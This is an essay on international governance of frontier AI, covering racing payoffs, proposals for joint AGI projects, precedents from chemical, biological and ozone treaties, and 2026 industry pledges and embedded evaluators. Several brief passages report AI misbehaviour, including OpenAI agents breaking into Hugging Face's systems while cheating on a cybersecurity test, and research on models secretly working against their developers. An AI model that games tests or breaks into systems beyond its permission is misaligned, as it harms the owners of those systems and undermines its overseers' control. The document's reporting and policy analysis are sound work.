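In the earlier game at g = 15, a state gets −30 if it holds back while its rival races and −5 if both race. A 0.9 percent stake in the gain would add only about 0.14 to the −30. The promise about sovereignty could be worth much more. If China believed it completely and no longer feared any loss from falling behind, holding back would be worth about −10, which is still worse than the −5 from racing. China would do better to hold back only if it also believed the project would use its lead to be careful. If that care reduced the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent, holding back would be worth about −2.

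So the plan could work for a rival that trusted the United States on both points, but common security is meant for rivals that don't trust each other. It also rejects the kind of decisive lead that MacAskill wants for a coalition of democracies. He admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, but thinks a UN project that included China would be less feasible and more likely to end in stalemate.

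The promise to renegotiate later is also worth less than it was in 1964. MacAskill would replace the treaty within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In 1964 Europe could expect to catch up with American satellites, but a country that has fallen behind in AGI may be much weaker by the time the talks begin. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up control later if its dominance is growing.

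### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's plan would change the least. Companies would still develop AGI under government regulation, but people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including those of rival powers, could buy a stake and expect the host country to respect it. There could be a single company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, or several competitors. He has no firm view on which is better.

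A share of the profits would not necessarily bring much control. In his example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If the company issued 999 class A shares and one class C share, each with the same right to profits, the owner of the class C share could outvote everybody else combined. A rival country with 200 class A shares would get a fifth of the profits but only a tenth of the votes.

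Bostrom defends the plan partly by comparing it with a national project. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8 percent of the world's population would own none of it. Stock ownership is also very unequal, but he calculates that it is slightly less so by a common measure of inequality.

He thinks foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned. He also hopes their governments might feel less need to race, though he says shares are certainly not enough currently to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

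The game supports his caution. If China owned 20 percent of an American company that captured the whole gain of 15, it would receive 3. If the United States raced and China held back, China's payoff would then rise from −30 to −27, still far below the −5 it would get by racing too. China's stake would not stop the United States from racing either, since racing alone would still bring it 7 instead of 10. Even if each country owned half of the other's industry, racing alone would still be worth 2.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

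Wider ownership could discourage racing when the gains are only slightly too large for a trust dilemma. At g = 6, a state earns 1 by racing alone. If it had to give its rival 20 percent of the gain, it would lose 0.2 and would prefer mutual restraint. Bostrom suggests that if leaders became convinced a race was extremely likely to end in disaster, the chance to own part of someone else's project might persuade them to stop. He would also accept arms control agreements alongside the shares. Common security would need those agreements because the ownership plan doesn't limit what a company can build.

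### Whether a rival's shares would be safe

A government that relied on shares in an American company would have to trust the US government not to confiscate them. Bostrom argues that US law protects property better than it protects treaties. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue for it in American courts. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other country with no remedy in those courts.

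Agreements to share a technology can fail, as Britain found in 1946, the year of the Baruch Plan. It had joined the Manhattan Project on the understanding that full cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Britain then had to build its own bomb at great expense.

Property rights are least reliable during national security crises, when they matter most for common security. Bostrom notes that American presidents have used emergency laws to freeze or seize foreign assets in such crises. A Chinese investor would be most likely to lose its shares when relations with the United States were at their worst, which is when the shares were supposed to reassure Beijing. Owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology either. The US order of June 2026 would have stopped a foreign shareholder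 in Anthropic from using the company's two newest models.

Bostrom suggests several ways to make confiscation harder. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in return. A group of countries could also hold digital keys that keep the American data centres running. No country could shut them down alone, but two-thirds of the group could do so if Washington broke its word. Powerful Americans who owned shares would have a financial reason to oppose confiscation.

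The United States would normally collect most of the tax on the profits of a company based there. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might therefore prefer an organisation like Intelsat, since a treaty could exempt their share from American tax.

### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

An international project might be slow and badly run. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes that allow AI to escape human control. Bostrom has similar doubts about any project run by treaty. He also expects spying to be a serious problem for a laboratory that recruits staff from all over the world.

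Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States make the daily decisions and that other countries have a say in only a few decisions. This would probably make the project faster, but partners would have little influence over how carefully the daily work is done, and most of the risk may come from the daily decisions.

A monopoly on AGI would also concentrate power. This is one of MacAskill's main reservations, and he thinks well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. He still prefers an international project to a purely American one, because partners who feared for their own independence would insist on checks and balances. Under his draft treaty, they would also set limits on the AI's basic instructions, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person.

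Bostrom's plan drew similar criticism on the online forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that the people who build a superintelligence could make it serve them at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials also abuse their positions. He pointed out that both the company and the host government would be able to stop a dangerous project, whereas a national project would have to satisfy only the government. That is an advantage for Americans, but a rival country would have no veto unless the company adopted something like the system of digital keys.

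Another reader objected to giving a fortune to founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that societies should be reluctant to punish people for investments that were legal at the time. He would accept higher taxes on very large gains, such as those above a trillion dollars, as long as the taxes did not amount to confiscation.

### Why companies might refuse

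Frontier developers have the least to fear from Bostrom's plan, because it lets them keep their business and raise money more easily. A public listing would still force them to disclose information that competitors could use, and it might weaken the founders' control. To address these problems, Bostrom suggests special share classes and exemptions from some disclosure rules.

Under MAGIC, private developers would lose their most advanced work, though their researchers might want to join the only laboratory that could still do it. Under MacAskill's plan, some companies would win contracts and any company could buy shares. In the earlier example at g = 4, a firm expects 2.5 from racing if the rival country holds back, so it would want at least that much from a contract. Companies that lost the bidding would have the same reason to resist unless someone compensated them. Bostrom doubts that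 even the winners would prefer contract work to running their own projects.

One of Forethought's companion notes suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and encouraging the others. Companies could then keep more of their business, if researchers can find a way to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. The note leaves open whether they can.

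AT&T had wanted to build its own satellite network, and the government was able to impose a different plan partly because it owned every rocket that could put a satellite into orbit. Frontier AI developers don't depend on the government in this way, because private companies own almost all the chips that train AI. A joint project would have to buy these companies out, persuade them to take part or use the law to stop them.

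## How earlier treaties dealt with profitable private industries

Governments have asked profitable industries to accept international control before. Chemical companies agreed to let foreign inspectors into their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and the makers of gases that damage the ozone layer accepted a ban on these products under the Montreal Protocol. Drug and biotechnology companies objected to similar inspections for biological weapons, and that plan collapsed in 2001.

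Before the CWC, arms control seldom affected private companies. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, cites inspections of missile plants under a US–Soviet treaty as one of the few exceptions.

### Sorting chemicals by danger and use

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. Members promise never to develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. But many of the chemicals used as weapons, or to make them, also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A ban on every chemical that could hurt people would have closed much of the chemical industry.

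The negotiators instead sorted the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Joe Biden, then a senator, explained them at a hearing nine days before the Senate voted on the treaty. The table uses his figures, from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Category | What it covers | Who must report | Expected in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
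| Schedule 2 | Direct precursors with limited commercial use | Producers and users, for most chemicals above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3 | Indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | Chemicals on no schedule | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

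Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries are exempt. The US Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, and more than 90 percent of them would only have to complete a three-page form giving their location and approximate production level. About 140 firms that handled scheduled chemicals would have to report more.

### Inspecting a plant without exposing its secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors on routine visits to check that a company's declaration is accurate and that its plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. These visits don't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would manage the visits, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his staff would first ask a company which rooms and procedures it wanted to keep private. They would then write these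 limits into a "facility agreement" with the OPCW.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

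Managed access limits what the inspectors see once they arrive. The host government negotiates with them over which places, records and data they can examine. Its officials may cover equipment, log off computers or restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If they keep the inspectors out of a room, they have to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, did not think this would work. She described a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified details of the propellant and how the plant made it. An inspector could also collect a sample secretly with a device that looked like a ballpoint pen. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what the inspectors' instruments revealed, but these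 would not stop someone from secretly taking a sample away.

Bailey feared industrial espionage mainly from challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Industry has therefore not suffered espionage through them, and managed access has never been used to settle a serious accusation.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war. Their reputation then suffered from Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed over Vietnam, and from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. The industry later changed its mind, and one explanation is that it hoped a treaty would repair its public image. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

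The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made more than 90 percent of the country's basic chemicals, worked with US negotiators for nearly 20 years. Its president, Fred Webber, said it had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's opponents. The association helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information, then tested them in seven trial inspections of chemical plants, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet from the ratification campaign.

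Trade limits gave companies another reason to want their government to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and since 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. The United States had pushed for such limits to put pressure on other countries, but they would have hurt American firms if the Senate had rejected the treaty. The association estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in trade was at risk. That was about 1 percent of the industry's exports, so the limits alone probably don't explain the industry's support.

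The companies also gave up very little. They sold more than $365 billion of chemicals a year, none of them chemical weapons. The armed forces did not lose much either, because Congress had decided in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile with or without a treaty. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but which states refuse to give up. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

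Even so, the treaty almost failed in the Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the manufacturers' association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who thought that big companies cope with regulation much better than small ones and that it protects them from new competitors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry wanted to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, a charge that Webber called shameful. Some fears were mistaken. Wayne Spears, who owned a pipe company, testified against the treaty, but Biden pointed out that inspectors would never visit him.

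*The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how the White House withdrew the treaty from the Senate in September 1996 because it expected to lose the vote. A month later, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which meant the treaty would enter into force six months later. The Senate approved it five days before that deadline by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary.

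The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One stopped inspectors from taking samples out of the United States, and Krepon and colleagues expected China, Russia and Iran to claim the same right. White House staff had offered this concession before the Republicans insisted on it. The chemical industry supported the treaty, but its support did not prevent changes that were justified partly as protecting industry.

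### What inspectors found and missed

By August 2015, the OPCW had carried out 3,000 industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and more than 80 countries had plants to inspect. It carried out another 200 in 2024 and reached its 500th in China, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members had finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

The known violations come from governments. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended its voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected it from punishment by the UN Security Council. Syria had declared 26 sites. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information that more than 100 others might have been involved (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Some of the OPCW's information about undeclared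 items came from Assad's weapons experts (OPCW, 2026). Syria's new government has cooperated. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights.

Britain regards Russia as the gravest threat to the treaty. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018 and riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine.

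Routine inspections help a government show that its companies are not making weapons without its knowledge. They are much less useful against a government that hides its own weapons programme or would help a company hide one. An AI agreement that relied on visits to declared data centres would have the same weakness.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned the programme's true size only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

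From 1995 to 2001, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the treaty. Under the chairman's final draft, governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some randomly chosen sites among these and could have investigated suspected violations.

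American drug companies opposed the random visits. They would accept investigations of specific suspicions, but they wanted strict limits on what inspectors could see. A drug may depend on a single engineered microbe, and an inspector who carried away a few cells could grow more. Companies also feared that the public would take any visit as a sign of guilt. They doubted that a visit could prove much, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a guilty company could clean it before inspectors arrived.

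The main American associations of drug and biotechnology companies had both endorsed the CWC in 1997, so the industry was not against inspection as such. But biological inspectors would have gone straight to the companies' most valuable property, which chemical inspectors had little reason to go near.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations ended. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats because it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities." He also said it would endanger business secrets and national security. The United States had the world's largest biological defence programme, and detailed declarations could have shown an enemy where it was weak. Weeks later *The New York Times* reported that this programme included secret projects, among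 them a test model of a Soviet germ bomb.

The industry's influence is hard to judge. George W. Bush's administration distrusted arms control generally and announced US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the same year. European governments supported the protocol although they had large drug companies of their own. Bush would probably have rejected the draft even if American companies had backed it.

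Companies probably had more influence before 2001. During the negotiations, US diplomats pressed for fewer and weaker visits to protect both companies and the defence programme. This made the draft less able to detect cheating, which then became the main reason for rejecting it. The protocol also had no strong supporters in American business, whereas the CWC had such supporters and still barely passed the Senate.

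Nobody has revived the protocol. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby consider a stronger convention unlikely in the near term. They think it would need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and expand foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then cut back that research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

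The substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. Suppose that a producer earns 3 from CFCs and could earn 4 from substitutes if CFCs disappeared. If it switches alone, its customers buy CFCs from somebody else and it earns nothing. It therefore keeps making CFCs, but it would rather have a ban that applies to every producer. (These numbers are invented too.)

In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group announced their support for international limits on CFCs, partly because American companies feared that Congress would again regulate them alone. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 while European producers carried on.

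Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont had wanted weaker limits. It did not announce until March 1988 that it would stop production altogether, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. The prospect of selling substitutes made the decision easier, as did the fact that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, but the evidence and the public alarm mattered too. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

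The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so a company could not escape the limits by moving to a non-member and exporting from there.

Poorer countries still had little reason to pay for more expensive chemicals to solve a problem they had not caused. The protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. China and India then joined. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, including $150 million for China and $82 million for India to close their CFC factories. The closure funding paid producers directly to stop making CFCs, unlike most of the benefit-sharing proposed for AI.

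Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have eliminated about 99 percent of the substances it controls. Cheating was also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists found from air samples, without needing factory inspections, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

The Montreal Protocol was an environmental treaty, not an agreement between military rivals. Secretly making CFCs gave a country no military edge, and giving them up did not make it easier to attack, so both *a* and *d* in the earlier game would be close to zero. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it cut CFCs alone. The protocol is good evidence about how to win over an industry, but provides little evidence about how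 to reassure an enemy.

### Would frontier developers accept similar terms?

Companies accepted controls under the chemical and ozone treaties because the limits were narrow, their trade secrets were protected, their competitors faced the same rules and they could still make a profit. Protecting secrets mattered less for the ozone treaty because scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

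Webber estimated that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and inspections under the CWC. A limit on training computation could also spare most companies, because few can afford the largest training runs. But it would restrict the main product of the companies it covered. Those companies would find MacAskill's limit easier to accept than the much lower one in the MIRI proposal, though MacAskill's is also more likely to allow a dangerous model to be trained.

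A dangerous chemical also has the same structure in every factory. Members of the CWC did not change the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals until 2019, when they added the Novichok agents. A limit on computation, by contrast, would have to tighten regularly as algorithms improved, so a developer that accepted it could not know how much of its business would still be legal in ten years.

**Protected secrets.** A frontier developer's secrets are more like a drug company's than a chemical plant's. Model weights are the developer's most valuable property, and someone who copied them would have the whole product, just as a rival with a few cells could grow a drug company's microbe. An agreement that limited only computation might avoid this problem, because inspectors could count chips and measure their use without reading the weights. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would automatically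 alert an international authority to unauthorised code or connections between chips.

Tests for dangerous capabilities would require access to the model. Inspectors could run them on the developer's computers, much as the Senate wanted chemical samples to stay in the United States. That would protect the weights, but the inspectors would have to trust that the company had given them the right model.

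Developers say they want equal burdens on all competitors. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, it explained that such promises do not work while competitors make none (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*). A binding rule for everyone would answer that objection, but it would also take away the leader's advantage, and Anthropic has asked Washington to preserve America's lead over China. Rumsfeld's warning applies here too, since a large developer might welcome rules that mainly kept smaller competitors out.

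Trade limits would be harder to use in an AI agreement. In the ozone treaty, they worked on countries that needed to trade with the members, and no major economy stayed outside for long. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, the members would have to threaten to limit trade with one of the world's two largest economies, and they could lose as much from those limits as the country they were trying to persuade.

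Frontier AI differs most from these earlier industries in how an agreement would affect profits. The chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, and DuPont could replace a small part of its business with a more expensive product. A frontier developer attracts customers and investors by training better models, the activity an agreement would restrict.

In the earlier example, a ban would have to bring the firm more than 2.5 in new profit at g = 4. At g = 15, it would have to bring more than 10.75 if the firm keeps the same three-quarters of the economic gain. Sales of today's models would not count as new profit, because the firm would also make those sales if it raced. DuPont's profit from substitutes was new in this sense, since they would not have sold well without the ban. A close equivalent for AI would be a safer kind of system that customers would buy only once the more dangerous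 kind was off the market. Nobody has yet shown that such a system could replace the income from frontier models.

Some developers might profit from a halt at first, because they would stop paying to train new models and go on selling the old ones. But if nobody could release a better model, customers would have less reason to prefer one company over another. Competitors could also offer models whose weights are free to download, and prices would probably fall towards the cost of running the chips.

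## Giving AI companies a formal role

The American chemical industry advised its government on the Chemical Weapons Convention, tested the inspections and then submitted to them. Governments depend even more on the knowledge of frontier AI developers. In 2026, these companies offered to help govern AI in several ways. They could fill four roles, and a rival state would value each differently.

| Role of the company | What it could add to an agreement between rivals | How it can fail |
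|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser | Governments learn what the systems can do and which limits would work | The company slants its advice, and officials can't check it |
| Party to a voluntary pledge | The company can act within days, before any law or treaty exists | The company withdraws when the promise becomes expensive |
| Inspected subject of binding law | A government gains facts it can show a rival, and penalties for violations | Inspectors lack access, skill or authority over secret work |
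| Co-author of the rules | Engineers can carry out the rules, and companies have a reason to support them | The rules protect a company's market or its country's lead |

### Chief executives at the G7

On 17 June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a private lunch in Évian, France, along with about a dozen other technology executives. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relies largely on CNBC's anonymous sources for what they said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly wanted a US-led coalition that would exclude China and cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

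Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks. He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

The executives were advising governments, but a company that helps run a standards body also writes rules. Their proposal had no signatories and no means of enforcement. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards but would not comment publicly.

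PYMNTS compares the coalition to NATO and fairly calls it a collective security organisation. Allies could use it to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and it might give them a common position for later talks with Beijing. But it could not produce mutual restraint with China, which would be outside it. The allies also had reason to be wary, because five days earlier Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

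Trump's executive order of June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge advice from industry. The order gave the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, down from 90 in the version he postponed in May. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says the delay followed objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

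Ninety days might have been too long, for instance if it delayed a model that could find and fix software flaws, or the companies might just have wanted to sell sooner. An official without independent experts can't tell which is true, and a foreign government is even less able to.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan

In July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among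 them.

The statement is better understood as advice, since it didn't bind the signers or their employers to do anything. The advice has some credibility because many of the signers would earn less if their industry slowed down.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

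1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its laboratory, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well, but he did not ask for a halt. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

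Competitors may want a general slowdown if much of their profit would come from taking each other's customers. The earlier example at g = 4 assumes that a firm's entire profit of 3 is new money, so the firm expects 2 even when everyone races and gains nothing from a general slowdown. Suppose instead that 2.5 of that profit comes from customers the firm takes from a competitor. If two such firms both race, each is left with a profit of 0.5 and an expected loss of 1 from a catastrophe, for a total of −0.5. Each would prefer that both slow down, which is worth 0. But racing alone is still worth 2.5, and slowing down alone leaves a firm with −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each chief executive can sincerely want a general slowdown and still keep racing until there is one.

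The same numbers could also be consistent with a cartel, in which competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, leaving their customers worse off. On 18 September, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds. They accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down. But according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that antitrust law does not let competitors jointly decide "that competition is too dangerous".

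Amodei had expected this problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety, but such a waiver might not cover an agreement to slow down. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

The plan's treatment of China is harder to reconcile with common security. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies, so he wants to deny it advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The Palme Commission thought that superiority brought no security, whereas Amodei thinks a lead lets the democracies be careful. In the earlier game, a state with a large enough lead can slow down without risking the loss of 20 from falling behind, but its rival has no such margin and may respond to the chip controls by racing harder.

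Early reactions in both countries were negative. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump, who still saw AI as a race to be won, rejected a slowdown. The two governments did agree later that month to hold talks on AI.

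### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Admitting outside evaluators was the only part of Amodei's plan that a company could carry out alone. The evaluators would check whether a developer follows its own safety practices, report incidents and study how it trains its models. If this worked, people outside the company would know what was happening inside it, and a treaty could later put similar evaluators under public authority.

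Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

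On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

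These agreements give outsiders more than they had before. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

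In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

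Even complete access would leave a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Inspectors under a treaty would also need far longer than the six days that outside researchers spent on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. Those researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details. A rival government would also need a reason to trust people whom an American company had chosen and sometimes paid.

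### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign.

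Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, so they are helping to write the rules as well as making a pledge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

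On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines for auditors and minimum controls, and also agreed that by the end of that month they would appoint the internal team and announce how they would introduce the controls. According to CNA, they would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Two months after the signing, none of the deadlines had arrived, and the companies faced no stated penalty for missing one.

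Similar promises have had modest results. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies were doing more to test models for flaws and label AI-generated content, but that there was no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' answers, could not tell whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

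The accord could still help a later agreement, because a company with working controls and an auditor is easier to inspect. But it doesn't limit how much computation a company uses, how capable its models become or how quickly it improves them, so a Chinese negotiator would find nothing in it that restrains the United States.

No Chinese company signed the accord either, but voluntary pledges can include both sides. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits, though each company chose its own limits.

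### Whether a company can hold back alone

Anthropic promised in 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its safety measures fell behind. In March 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning fits the prisoner's dilemma described above, in which slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a firm. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

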